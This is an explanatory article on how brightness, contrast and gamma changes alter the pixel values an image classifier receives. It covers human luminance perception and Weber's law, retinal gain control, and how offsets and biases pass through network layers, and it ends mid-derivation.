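# Why shifts in pixel values that people ignore can change what a neural network sees

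## Pixel values and what an image classifier does with them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that an automatic procedure has tuned on labelled examples. They are highly accurate on ordinary photographs, but a change in brightness or contrast can alter the label even when a person can still easily tell what the object is.

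Suppose an editing program copies a photograph of a cat and adds 10 to every stored number in the copy, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On a screen the copy looks slightly lighter, if the viewer notices any change, and the cat is as easy to recognise as before. The 10 was chosen without reference to any particular network, whereas an attacker finds an adversarial perturbation by searching for a change that causes an error in one. To explain why a classifier might still label the two files differently, this section starts with the numbers in the files and the arithmetic a classifier performs on them.

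### How a file stores a picture

A colour image file holds three numbers, called pixel values, for each point of the picture, one each for red, green and blue. Each value runs from 0, where that colour is dark, to 255, where it is at its maximum. A picture of 224 by 224 points, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528 pixel values. Software often divides them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which turns a change of 10 into a change of about 0.039.

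A few statistics summarise these numbers. The mean is their average and reflects the overall brightness of the picture. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and it roughly measures contrast. The histogram counts how many pixel values fall at each level. In an introductory lecture, Maji (2026) uses a toy image of four grey pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, which have a mean of 78.25 and a standard deviation of 90.3. None of these statistics depends on where in the picture a value sits, so shuffling the pixels of the cat photograph would make the cat unrecognisable but leave all three unchanged.

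Pixel values are also not amounts of light. The physical quantity is luminance, the intensity of light from a surface or screen, weighted by the eye's sensitivity. The link between the two is a curve in the sRGB standard, which Stokes, Anderson and Chandrasekar (1996), in *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet*, proposed with colleagues at Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft, and which almost all systems for viewing web content now assume. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*, from the body that sets web standards, gives the calculation. Let v be a pixel value divided by 255. The light from that channel, as a fraction of its maximum, is

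- v / 12.92, if v is at most 0.04045;
- ((v + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, if v is larger.

Relative luminance is then 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B, where R, G and B are the three results. Green counts about ten times as much as blue.

A pixel's stored value is not proportional to the light it gives off. A grey pixel at 128, halfway up the scale, gives off only about 22% of the light of a white one. Raising a dark grey from 20 to 30 increases its light by 86%, while raising a light grey from 200 to 210 increases it by only 12%, even though the light grey gains eleven times as much light. An image that is half black and half white has nearly the same mean pixel value as a plain grey image at 128, but emits more than twice the light. Adding 10 levels to every pixel therefore changes the light by different amounts in the shadows and the highlights, and a network that receives the stored values works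 on a very different scale from that of the light itself.

### Offset, gain, gamma and clipping

The copy of the cat photograph is an example of a uniform change, one that applies the same rule to every pixel. The basic case is

x' = ax + c

where x is the old pixel value and x' the new one. The constant c is the offset. It moves the mean by c and leaves the standard deviation alone, so the histogram slides sideways without changing shape. The positive factor a is the gain. It multiplies the mean and the standard deviation alike, and stretches or squeezes the histogram. OpenCV's *Changing the contrast and brightness of an image!*, a tutorial for a widely used image-processing library, has the same formula, though the name there for the offset is "bias", a word with another meaning inside a neural network. Contrast controls in photo editors often combine the two parts. OpenCV observes that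 the contrast tool in the editor Gimp seems to stretch values around the centre of the range, which amounts to a gain plus a compensating offset.

This formula also covers a common physical event, a doubling of the light in a scene, which changes the stored values by a gain and a small offset as long as the camera follows the standard curve and nothing reaches the top of the scale. The International Color Consortium's *sRGB* gives the curve from light to stored value as 1.055 C^(1/2.4) − 0.055 for all but the darkest tones, where C is the light. Replacing C with 2C gives a new stored value of about 1.33 times the old one plus 4.7 grey levels.

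A gamma change replaces each pixel value x with x' = 255 (x / 255)^γ. The same formula applies to every pixel, but it is nonlinear. Black and white stay the same, while the tones between them get lighter if γ is below 1 and darker if it is above 1.

When a rule produces a pixel value that the file cannot hold, clipping replaces it with the nearest value the file can hold. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, include clipping in their definition of an offset: 170 plus 100 becomes 255, and 100 minus 120 becomes 0. Subtraction can reverse an offset only if no values were clipped. After an offset of 20, for example, pixels at 240 and 250 both become 255, so subtracting 20 cannot restore the difference between them.

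The four-pixel image shows what each change does to the statistics.

| Change | Pixel values | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56, 231, 24, 2 | 78.3 | 90.3 |
| Offset of 10 | 66, 241, 34, 12 | 88.3 | 90.3 |
| Gain of 0.5 (before rounding) | 28, 115.5, 12, 1 | 39.1 | 45.1 |
| Gamma of 0.5 | 119, 243, 78, 23 | 115.8 | 81.0 |
| Offset of 30, with clipping | 86, 255, 54, 32 | 106.8 | 87.7 |

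Comparing the histograms of two real images can show how much their pixel statistics differ. Sikar and Garcez took frames from a driving simulator and computed the overlap of their histograms, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For one pair of frames the overlap was 0.83. Adding an offset of 40 to one frame lowered it to 0.63, an offset of 80 to 0.28, and an offset of 120 to 0.11. Offsets of that size visibly brighten the frame, but the overlap describes only the pixel values, not how well a person can still make out the road.

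Researchers use "shift" for movement as well as for a change in pixel values. Sikar and Garcez, for example, discuss earlier experiments with horizontally translated images of handwritten digits. Translation moves each pixel value to a new place and, except for effects at the image's borders, leaves the histogram unchanged. An offset changes every value but leaves every edge and outline in place. A network that handles one well may handle the other badly.

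### The parts of a classifier

The simplest classifier computes its scores in a single step. In Maji's lecture, the input is a picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three channels, given as a list of 3,072 numbers, and the output is 10 class scores, one for each possible label. To get a score, the classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias. Each class has its own weights and bias, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score.

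Suppose a classifier for the four-pixel image has made-up weights of 0.1, 0.1, −0.5 and 0 for "cat" and 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.1 for "dog", with both biases zero. The cat score is 5.6 + 23.1 − 12 + 0 = 16.7 and the dog score is 11.2 + 0 + 4.8 + 0.2 = 16.2, so the label is "cat". Adding 10 to every pixel value would lower the cat score to 13.7, because the cat weights sum to −0.3, and raise the dog score to 21.2, because the dog weights sum to 0.5. The label would then be "dog".

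A picture with 3,072 pixel values can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores tie. *Lecture 3* (Krishna and Pratt, 2024) describes this simple classifier's boundaries as linear, the many-dimensional counterpart of straight lines. Adding 10 to every pixel value moves the point by 10 along every axis. Whether the label changes depends on how close the boundary was and whether it lay in that direction.

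Neural networks for images process the pixel values in many steps before computing class scores. These steps usually use filters, which are small grids of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the grid by the weights, sums the products and adds a bias. A filter with the weights −1 and 1 side by side and a bias of −20 gives 20 where the values go from 50 to 90, and −60 where they go from 90 to 50. Many networks then apply the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This filter then responds to edges that go from dark to bright and gives zero for the opposite kind. A layer is a set of such filters applied to the same input, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. Because of the ReLU, a stack of layers can produce decision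 boundaries that bend, which a stack of purely linear steps could not.

Training, rather than an engineer, sets a network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. ResNet-50, a standard network in this field, has 25,557,032 of them. During training, an algorithm runs labelled pictures from a dataset through the network, measures the error in the scores, moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The best-known dataset is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which networks like ResNet-50 learn 1,000 classes. The procedure contains no rule that brightness is irrelevant to what an object is, so a network becomes insensitive to brightness only as far as its design and training pictures make it so.

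### Standardisation with fixed constants

Before the first layer, most classifiers standardise the pixel values, which means subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. PyTorch's *resnet50*, the documentation of ResNet-50 in a widely used neural-network library, gives the recipe: resize and crop the picture, rescale its values to the range from 0 to 1, subtract 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from the red, green and blue channels, and divide by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. For red, the number that reaches the network is

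(x − 0.485) / 0.229

with x on the scale from 0 to 1. Black becomes −2.12 and full red 2.25. A red value of 128 becomes 0.07 and a red value of 138 becomes 0.25, so 10 grey levels amount to about 0.17 standard deviations. (The figures for green and blue are nearly the same.)

This step preserves a change in brightness because it uses the same constants for every picture. An offset of c in the red channel becomes an offset of c / 0.229, added to every red value in the image. Subtracting each picture's own mean would remove the offset, but would also discard the picture's overall brightness. A shift of 0.17 is small on a scale more than four units long, but in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels it changes all 50,176 red values at once and in the same direction.

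The unit is somewhat informal. According to PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the library's developers obtained the constants by a process roughly equivalent to computing the mean and standard deviation of each picture in a subset of ImageNet and averaging the results. The record of which subset they used is lost. So 0.229 is close to the typical spread of values within one photograph. The spread of all the photographs pooled together would be larger, since it would include the differences in brightness between them. That page, from an older edition of the documentation, prescribes these constants for all the library's pre-trained classifiers, but PyTorch later warned that there is no standard way to prepare an image, because it depends on how each model was trained.

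### Covariate shift

Developers evaluate a classifier on a test set of pictures that were not used in training but usually come from the same source as the training pictures. If the pictures it is given later have different statistics, but the correct label for each picture is still the same, the change is called covariate shift. *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (You, Li and Zhao, 2021) describes it as a difference between the two settings in P(x), the probability of a given input x, while P(y | x), the probability of the label y given that input, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a network that learns to recognize cats and dogs from photographs and then has to classify cartoons.

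Adding 10 to every pixel value in a test set fits the definition, since a slightly lighter cat is still a cat. The shift is mild because photographs already vary in brightness, and many of the lightened pictures will still resemble something in the training data. In the terms of *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), it would count as a near shift rather than a far one. The definition stops applying at an offset of 255, which turns every picture white, so that no label is correct.

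High test accuracy does not guarantee high accuracy under a covariate shift, as *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes for predictors in general. Accuracy is an average over the pictures in the test set, so it does not reflect kinds of pictures that the set lacks. Two networks could both label 76% of the ImageNet test pictures correctly and behave quite differently on brightened copies. The test score is still informative, since a network that is better on one set is often better on another, but it does not by itself show how either network responds to an offset.

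Checking for a shift between two sets of pictures is difficult. Every pixel of every channel is a separate feature, as *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) points out, so a full comparison would need the joint distribution of all of them. Means and histograms are more practical to compare and can reveal a difference, but two sets may still differ even if their means and histograms match.

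When the second test set consists of new photographs, accuracy may also drop because those photographs are harder or mislabeled. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) relies on test sets whose labels people have reviewed, and cites evidence that people do about equally well on the original ImageNet test set and on ImageNetV2, a later replication of it. Even then, the cause of a drop can be hard to identify. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes a large loss of accuracy on newly collected images that later work traced mainly to a statistical bias in how the images had been collected. With a uniform change in pixel values, both test sets contain the same photographs with the same labels, so any difference in accuracy must come from the pixel values. However, such a change is artificial, and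 the same 2022 work reports that robustness to synthetic changes does not necessarily carry over to natural ones.

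## What it means that people see no change

Saying that people "see no change" when a classifier's label changes can mean three things. The change to the image may be undetectable, meaning that an observer cannot see any difference even when comparing the two images directly. It may be input-only, meaning that it alters the numbers the network receives but not the picture on the screen. Or it may be recognition-preserving, meaning that it is visible, sometimes plainly, but the object is as easy to recognise as before.

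To show that a change is undetectable, an experimenter has to ask people to tell the original and changed images apart and find that they do no better than guessing. Inspecting the software is enough to show that a change is input-only. To show that a change preserves recognition, the experimenter has to measure how accurately and quickly people name the object. An undetectable change also preserves recognition, since someone who cannot tell two images apart has no basis for naming them differently, but many changes that preserve recognition are easy to see.

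### Three hard cases

Whether people can detect an offset of 2 grey levels depends on how light the picture is, how the two versions are presented and what the observer has to do. The next two subsections give the measurements needed to judge this.

The second case is a file that a program reads with the wrong scale. If the program divides the pixel values by 255 twice before standardising them for ResNet-50, every red value ends up between −2.12, the value for black, and −2.10. The network receives an almost uniformly black picture, while a person at the screen still sees the original photograph. This input-only change does not test human vision. People shown the network's input as a picture would see a black rectangle and fail to recognise the photograph too. An error on such an input therefore comes from a fault in the software and is no evidence that people tolerate the change better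 than the network.

If an editor halved every pixel value in a photograph of a cat, white would drop to about 21% of its former luminance, and anyone comparing the two versions would notice the difference. People would see "no change" only in the sense that the cat is still obviously a cat. Even that depends on the photograph. If the cat were in deep shadow, with pixel values between 2 and 10, halving would leave values between 1 and 5, and rounding would merge some tones that used to be distinct.

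### Weber's law and an offset of two levels

The smallest change that an observer reliably detects is the just-noticeable difference. According to Weber's law, it is a fixed fraction of the starting intensity:

ΔI = k · I

where I is the starting intensity, ΔI is the just-noticeable difference and k is the Weber fraction. The law goes back to experiments on weights, as *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* recounts, and Gustav Fechner later took it to mean that perceived intensity grows with the logarithm of physical intensity.

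This example uses a screen whose white has a luminance of 100 candelas per square metre (cd/m²) and a k of 0.02, a value often quoted for large, steady fields that share an edge. On the sRGB curve, a grey of 128 has a luminance of 21.6 cd/m² and a grey of 130 has 22.3, an increase of about 0.74 cd/m², or 3.4%. The just-noticeable difference is 0.02 × 21.6 = 0.43 cd/m², so the observer should see the step. If k were 0.05, the just-noticeable difference would be 1.08 cd/m² and the step would be invisible. Turning up the screen's brightness doesn't change either result, because it multiplies the luminance and the increase by the same factor.

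The same step in pixel value raises luminance by a larger percentage in dark tones than in light ones. Going from 20 to 22 raises it by about 15%, and going from 240 to 242 by only 1.9%. In practice the first figure is smaller, because room light reflected from the screen adds to the dark tones. With a k of 0.02, the same offset could be visible in the dark parts of a photograph and invisible in the lightest ones. Equal steps in luminance don't look equal either. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* shows a series of grey samples on a dark background, and the jumps in perceived brightness are most distinct among the darkest samples.

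The value of k depends on the viewing conditions. *Luminance discrimination of brief flashes under various conditions of adaptation* (Cornsweet and Pinsker, 1965) reports experiments in which two observers sat in the dark and saw two disks, one above the other, for 4.5 milliseconds. They chose which disk had slightly more light and learned at once whether they were right. The threshold, the difference at which about 75% of answers were correct, was a constant fraction of the luminance over a range of at least 100,000 to 1. When both disks instead shone steadily and one briefly received extra light, the fraction was very large at low luminances and fell to nearly the earlier level only at high ones. In a third version, the eye adapted to the light and then spent five seconds in darkness before the flash, and the results were almost the same as in the first. The deviation from Weber's law with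 steady disks therefore came from flashing the light onto a retina that was already active, not from the state of its light-sensitive pigment.

These observers also reported that, at low luminances, they could pick the right disk even when the two did not look different in brightness, though they found it hard to say what they based the choice on. People can therefore detect some changes even when two pictures look the same to them. If experimenters only ask people whether two pictures look different, they will miss some changes that a forced choice with feedback would reveal.

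Clutter considerably raises the contrast people need to see a difference in luminance. *Influence of Spatial and Chromatic Noise on Luminance Discrimination* reports an average threshold across 40 observers of 24% luminance contrast in patterns without colour noise, and 39% with the strongest colour noise. A difference of 3.4% inside such a pattern would be far too small to see. An offset differs somewhat because it changes the whole photograph at once, but the result suggests that thresholds for plain grey patches are of little use for predicting what people see in textured images.

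When people see the pictures one after the other, they also have to remember the first one. *The influence of spatial pattern on visual short-term memory for contrast* reports that the smallest detectable difference in contrast grew as the gap between two patterns increased from 0.3 to 5 seconds. *Short-Term Memory Affects Color Perception in Context* reports that hue thresholds were on average 1.6 times higher when observers had to remember one of the colours. Neither result is about luminance, but if luminance behaved like hue, a threshold of 2% would rise to 3.2%, and the step from 128 to 130 would be only just above it.

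So people can probably see the two-level offset when two plain grey patches touch, but they probably wouldn't notice it when looking at one patch and then the other. We can call it undetectable only for a specified picture and way of viewing it.

### Pixel norms and just-noticeable differences

Research on adversarial perturbations usually skips such measurements and treats a change as invisible if it is numerically small. The usual yardstick is a pixel norm. If dᵢ is the change in the i-th pixel value, the p-norm of the whole change is

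(Σ |dᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the 2-norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute change. The 0-norm is the number of values that changed. A colour picture of 299 by 299 points has 268,203 pixel values, so shifting every value by 2 gives a 1-norm of 536,406, a 2-norm of about 1,036 and an ∞-norm of 2, if no values clip.

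*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that 27 of the 32 papers on attacks it reviewed measured the size of the change with pixel norms. About a fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

To test the assumption, the study recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Each participant saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed arrow keys to strengthen or weaken a change one step at a time. They were asked to submit the picture when it became just noticeably different from the original, which they could step back to see again. Of the ten kinds of change, some affected a single pixel value, some affected a patch or a scattering of points, one affected every value in the picture, and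 two came from adversarial attacks on a classifier. If some norm matched human perception, its value at the just-noticeable point would be the same for all ten.

The size at which people noticed a change depended on the kind of change, whichever norm was used to measure it. Of the changes tested, the one that altered every value is closest to the uniform changes of interest here. It raised values below 128 and lowered the others by the same amount, which mostly reduces contrast but also scrambles tones close to 128. For the macaw image, the median participant noticed this change at a 2-norm of about 4,402, or 8.5 grey levels per value, which is enough to cut the luminance of a grey at 128 by about 14%. The perturbation from one of the attacks became noticeable at a 2-norm of only 1,049, or about 2 levels per value (as a root mean square). A contrast change of two levels per value would have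 nearly the same 2-norm as that perturbation, but it would be less than a quarter as strong as the contrast change people noticed.

The main reason is that a norm, like a histogram, does not depend on how values are arranged in the image. An attack tends to shift the values of neighbouring pixels in different directions, which produces a fine grain, whereas a smooth change shifts the values across large areas together and creates few new edges.

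A visible change can also have a small norm. On the panda, a change to 96 scattered points became noticeable at a 1-norm of 8,928, while one of the attack patterns had to reach 1,068,581, about 120 times as much. An offset of two levels has 60 times the 1-norm at which the scattered points became noticeable. Conversely, many participants never noticed a change in the red value of a single pixel, even at the maximum strength of 128 levels, where its ∞-norm was 64 times that of the two-level offset.

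Where a change falls in the picture also affects how easily people notice it. The median participant noticed a change to 288 red values at 62 levels when the values were scattered across the cat picture, and at 37 levels when they were around the cat's eyes. Changes of equal strength to the same number of pixel values have the same p-norm whatever p is, so no choice of p could account for the difference.

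Three other measures, including one based on a neural network's internal representation, were no better at giving a constant value. For the macaw image, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* reports a median distance in the network's last hidden layer of 13.6 for a barely noticeable attack and 1.8 for barely noticeable scattered red dots. So changes that are equally hard for people to see can shift a network's internal representation by very different amounts. The 3-norm was the best approximation tested, but its values still varied a lot between kinds of change.

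The figure of 8.5 levels should not be read as a limit of human vision. The participants used their own screens and their own idea of "just noticeable", and unlike the observers in 1965 they received no feedback, so a forced-choice test might well have shown that they could detect smaller changes. The figure is still better evidence than the informal estimates sometimes used instead. For instance, *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) estimates from a series of examples that the perturbations from one attack become visible above an average of 15 per pixel or a maximum of 100. It attributes the gap between those numbers to how the changes concentrated on the object.

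### From luminance to perceived lightness

Thresholds explain why people miss small changes, but not why they still see the same cat in a much darker photograph. Part of the answer is that luminance, the amount of light reaching the eye from a surface, is a poor guide to what an object is. It depends on how much light falls on the surface, how much the surface reflects and what the air in between does to the light. Morgenstern, Rukmini and colleagues (2014) point out in *Properties of artificial neurons that report lightness based on accumulated experience* that these causes cannot be separated from the image alone. For example, a white page that reflects 90% of the light in a dim room sends less light to the eye than a black card that reflects 5% of full sunlight. An animal that judged surfaces by luminance alone would misjudge them whenever the light changed.

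Compensation begins in the retina. In light adaptation, also called luminance gain control, nerve cells become less sensitive as the background gets brighter. Schwartz and Rieke (2013), in *Controlling gain one photon at a time*, measured this in the primate retina by flashing dim lights on backgrounds of different strength and recording from ganglion cells, whose fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. The gain, meaning the response per unit of flash strength, followed the formula

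G = G_D / (1 + I_B / I₀)

where G_D is the maximum gain, I_B is the background and I₀ is the background that halves the gain. On a background of 9 I₀, the gain is a tenth of its maximum. If the background and the flash both double, the gain falls to a nineteenth, and the response to the flash is 2/19 instead of 1/10 of what the original flash would produce at full gain, a rise of only 5%. The cell therefore responds mainly to the ratio between flash and background, as Weber's law would suggest.

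The gain followed this pattern over roughly a 1,000-fold range of backgrounds. It also adjusted quickly, falling with a time constant of about 0.1 seconds after the background brightened and recovering with a time constant of about 0.4 seconds after it dimmed. This speed matters because the input to a visual neuron can change more than 1,000-fold a few times a second as the eyes move around a scene. These recordings used very dim light, in which only the rods (the receptors for night vision) contribute, so the numbers do not apply to a person looking at a bright screen.

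Retinal cells also respond to local differences. Many have a receptive field, the patch of the image that affects the cell, with a centre and a surround that have opposite effects: light in the centre excites the cell and light in the surround inhibits it, or the reverse. In an idealised cell, the response is the centre minus the average of the surround. A centre of 60 on a surround of 50 gives 10, and adding 2 to both still gives 10, so the subtraction removes an offset. Doubling the light raises the response to 20, but if the cell also divides by the background level, as light adaptation roughly does, the response is 0.2 before and after the doubling, so the gain is removed too. Real cells do both only approximately, and they act on light, so a constant added to the stored pixel values does not reach them as a constant change in light.

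A further adjustment, contrast gain control, makes some cells less sensitive where the local contrast is high, which keeps strong patterns from driving them to their limit. In *Contrast and Luminance Gain Control in the Macaque's Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, Raghavan, Kelly and colleagues (2023) recorded from the relay station between the retina and the visual cortex in three anaesthetised macaques. They showed the animals drifting stripes with contrasts from about 1% to 80% at three levels of mean luminance. Only cells in the magnocellular layers adapted to contrast, becoming less sensitive to slow changes as it rose but staying sensitive to fast ones. These cells and those in the parvocellular layers both adapted to luminance, and the two kinds of adaptation were independent. The results resembled earlier ones from ganglion cells in the macaque retina, which suggests that both mechanisms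 start there.

This evidence limits the idea that the visual system discards contrast at the outset. If a photograph loses contrast, the parvocellular pathway presumably passes on a weaker signal, and the processing that still lets people recognise the object must happen later or work with that weaker signal. Admittedly, showing stripes to an anaesthetised monkey is very different from asking a person to name a cat.

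A surface seems to keep roughly the same shade when the illumination changes, an effect called lightness constancy. It depends on context, which can also mislead. A grey patch looks lighter on a dark surround than on a light one of the same width, even though the patch's luminance is the same. In *Effect of stimulus width on simultaneous contrast*, the surround shifted perceived brightness by about 8% for the widest bars and 30% for the narrowest. Constancy is also incomplete. In *Characterization of human lightness discrimination thresholds for independent spectral variations*, the six observers needed larger differences to tell two shades apart when the strength of the light and the reflectance of the background objects both varied than when only one did.

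Context also explains why the darkened photograph looks darker at all. When a cloud dims a whole scene, adaptation can compensate for most of the change. When one picture on a screen gets darker, the viewer can compare it with the frame, the rest of the screen and the room, which stay as they were. But the relations inside the picture, which the viewer needs to find the outline of the cat, remain largely intact.

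### Recognition when luminance and contrast vary

Physiology makes it plausible that people recognise objects regardless of brightness, but the claim needs behavioural evidence. *Humans and deep networks largely agree* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016) reports relevant experiments with 89 participants in total, who sorted computer-rendered objects into cars, ships, motorcycles and animals. In the main version, each picture appeared for 25 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 25 milliseconds and then a noise pattern, which left time for little more than a first pass of visual processing. The objects varied in size, position and rotation, and appeared on plain grey or natural backgrounds.

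Such variations also alter a picture's brightness and contrast, so the researchers checked whether these could explain the results. They measured luminance as the mean of a picture's pixel intensities and contrast as the standard deviation divided by the mean, then correlated both with accuracy and reaction time. The correlations were small, and almost none were statistically significant. But rotation in depth made the task much harder. Removing it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on natural backgrounds at the highest level of variation.

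The analysis shows that ordinary differences in brightness between pictures had little bearing on how well people recognised the objects, even at a glance. The researchers concluded more broadly that changes in luminance and contrast do not affect human performance on the task. But they did not brighten or darken any pictures on purpose. Luminance and contrast varied only because the pictures showed different objects in different poses, and a correlation over that range cannot show what happens outside it. The result fits the idea of a recognition-preserving change but does not establish how large such a change may be.

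Large or sudden changes in luminance do affect what people see. In *Effects of Mean Luminance Changes on Human Contrast Perception*, the luminance of the whole screen jumped sevenfold, from 14 to 98 cd/m², at the moment a striped target appeared. The jump made the target seem to have less contrast. Except for faint targets, the loss was nearly fixed, at between about 0.03 and 0.08 depending on the observer, on a scale where 1 is full contrast. People can miss a gentler change, such as a drop of as much as 20% in an office's light over a few seconds.

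Recognition must also fail once contrast is low enough. At the lowest contrasts Raghavan and colleagues used, the responses of many parvocellular cells were indistinguishable from noise. Rounding in the file format also sets a limit. If a photograph's contrast is reduced around a middle grey of 128 with a gain of 0.001, every pixel value rounds to 128, leaving nothing for a person or a network to recognise.

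## How a uniform change in pixel values passes through a network

Like an idealised retinal cell, a filter in a neural network can ignore a constant added to every pixel, but only if its weights add up to zero. Otherwise the constant changes the first layer's output, and the label may change too, depending on the biases and later layers.

### The first layer

A filter's output at each position is z = w · x + b, where w · x is the sum of the pixel values x under the filter, each multiplied by its weight, and b is the bias. Suppose a uniform change replaces every x with ax + c. The sum of the products becomes a(w · x) + cS, where S is the weight sum, the total of all the weights in the filter. Since w · x equals z − b, the new output is

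z' = az + cS + (1 − a)b

For a pure offset, a is 1, so the formula reduces to z' = z + cS. Cotogni and Cusano (2022), in *Offset equivariant networks and their applications*, derive the same result for a whole convolutional layer, where the output at every position shifts by the offset times the sum of the filter's weights.

The edge filter described earlier has weights of −1 and 1, which sum to zero, and a bias of −20. Where the pixel values go from 50 to 90, its output is 20. Adding 10 to every pixel changes those values to 60 and 100, and the output is still 20. A filter that averages four pixels has weights of 0.25 each, which sum to 1, so its output rises by the full 10.

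Gain affects both kinds of filter. Halving the pixel values at the edge, to 25 and 45, lowers the edge filter's output from 20 to 0. The output would have halved to 10, but the bias stays at −20 while the signal shrinks, so the term (1 − a)b subtracts another 10. The filter therefore no longer responds to an edge that a person could still see in the darker picture.

Small weights can add up to a large S. A filter that covers 7 by 7 points in three colour channels has 147 weights. If they average 0.01, S is 1.47, and an offset of 10 grey levels, about 0.17 after the usual standardisation, changes the output by about 0.26 at every position in the picture. Standardisation divides each channel by a different constant, so a filter that subtracts green from red, with a weight of 1 on red and −1 on green, no longer cancels an offset exactly. The remainder is tiny, about −0.004 for an offset of 10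 levels.

### A network with two pixels

A toy network shows how such a shift can change a label. Its input is a picture of two pixels with the values 0.4 and 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 102 and 153 in grey levels. It has two units, each of which computes a weighted sum, adds a bias and applies a ReLU:

- Unit A has weights of −1 and 1 and a bias of 0, so it responds when the right pixel is brighter than the left. Its weight sum is 0.
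- Unit B has weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.1, so it responds when the two pixels together exceed 1.1. Its weight sum is 2.

The margin for class 1 is A − 3B. The network outputs label 1 if the margin is positive and label 2 if it is negative.

| Offset | Pixel values | A | B | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.04 (10 levels) | 0.44, 0.64 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
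| 0.07 (18 levels) | 0.47, 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.09 (23 levels) | 0.49, 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 2 |

Unit A gives 0.2 in every row. Unit B's sum starts at 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0. An offset of c raises that sum by 2c. Until c reaches 0.05, the sum stays negative and nothing downstream changes. Beyond that, the margin is 0.5 − 6c, which reaches zero at c = 0.083, or about 21 grey levels.

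An offset of 21 levels increases the luminance of the darker pixel by about half and that of the lighter one by about a third, so anyone comparing the two versions would notice it. The right pixel is still brighter than the left by the same 0.2. Two pixels contain no object to recognise, but a comparable change to a photograph would leave its contents recognisable.

The network also responds differently to brightening and darkening. Darkening the picture pushes unit B further below its threshold, so no negative offset can produce the label 2. A test that only darkened pictures would therefore miss this error. An offset of 10 levels has no effect, but an offset of 25 levels can still have a large one, because the ReLU outputs zero until the shift pushes unit B above its threshold.

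A deep network has many units that switch on or off at different values of the offset c. Between these values, the network's margin is a straight-line function of c, and at each of them the slope can change. If channel k of the first layer has weight sum S_k, and a second-layer filter's weights on that channel add up to T_k, then the filter's output moves by c times the sum of all the products S_k T_k, as long as no ReLU switches on or off. Contributions from different channels can cancel or reinforce each other.

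### Changing the biases cancels the offset

The toy network makes its error because unit B's bias is wrong for the brighter picture. For an offset of 0.1, lowering that bias from −1.1 to −1.3 restores the unit's original sum of −0.1. Unit A needs no change because its weights sum to zero. With this one change, the network produces the same output for the brightened picture as for the original.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, prove this for any network whose first layer adds biases to weighted sums. If every input shifts by m, the new bias is

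b₂ = b₁ − w · m

and for a uniform offset w · m is just cS. The first layer's outputs are then the same as before, so all later layers and the label are the same too. They demonstrated it with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They trained the network on digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every value and adjusted the first-layer biases without any retraining. Both versions classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The change was input-only.

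The experiment tested saliency methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a label. Several of them gave different answers for the two versions, even though both versions always give the same label. The shifted digits were no harder to tell apart than the originals, because a uniform offset without clipping preserves every difference between pixels. Some network can therefore classify the shifted pictures just as accurately, and a trained network that fails on them has the wrong biases for them. If the pixel values are also multiplied by a known gain a, dividing the first-layer weights by a and changing the bias from b to b − cS/a undoes the whole change ax + c.

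This repair works only if the offset is the same for every picture. In the toy network, an unbrightened picture with both pixels at 0.6 gives A = 0 and B = 0.1, which clearly puts it in class 2 with a margin of −0.3. After unit B's bias is changed to −1.3, the same picture gives B = 0 and a margin of 0, which is a tie. If some pictures are brighter and others darker than the training pictures, no single set of adjusted biases fits them all.

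Kindermans and colleagues also used non-uniform shifts, such as adding the same chequered pattern to every digit. Their network could cancel these because each unit takes the whole picture as input and has its own bias. A convolutional filter has one bias for all positions, so it can cancel a uniform offset but generally not a pattern that varies across the picture.

### Gain in networks without biases

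Biases also explain most of what a gain does to a simple ReLU network. If b is zero, the first-layer formula for a pure gain becomes z' = az. *Net2Net* (2025) gives the short proof that this extends to a whole network. Multiplying a number by a positive factor does not change its sign, so the ReLU sets the same outputs to zero as before and passes the others on a times as large. Each layer therefore multiplies its output by a, and for the network f as a whole

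f(ax) = a f(x)

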